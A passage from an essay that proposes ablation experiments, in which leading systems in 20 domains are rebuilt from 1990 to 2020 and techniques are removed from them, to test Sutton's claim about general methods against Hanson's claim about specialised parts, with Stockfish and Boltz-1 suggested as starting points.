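Researchers would also need to take working systems apart. They could choose 20 domains without looking at which methods had succeeded there, and rebuild each domain's leading systems from 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020. They would then remove techniques one at a time and in pairs, retune the remaining system properly, and measure how much performance it lost.

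If Sutton is right, removing the specialised parts should matter less as computing power grows, and eventually not at all. Hanson's argument implies that many specialised parts would account for most of the gain at every date, with new ones replacing those that no longer help. If most of the gain disappears when researchers remove either the general or the specialised techniques, the two work mainly in combination, and neither account is enough.

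The largest language models would be too expensive to retrain dozens of times. Smaller systems with public code, such as Stockfish and the open protein model Boltz-1, would be a practical place to start.
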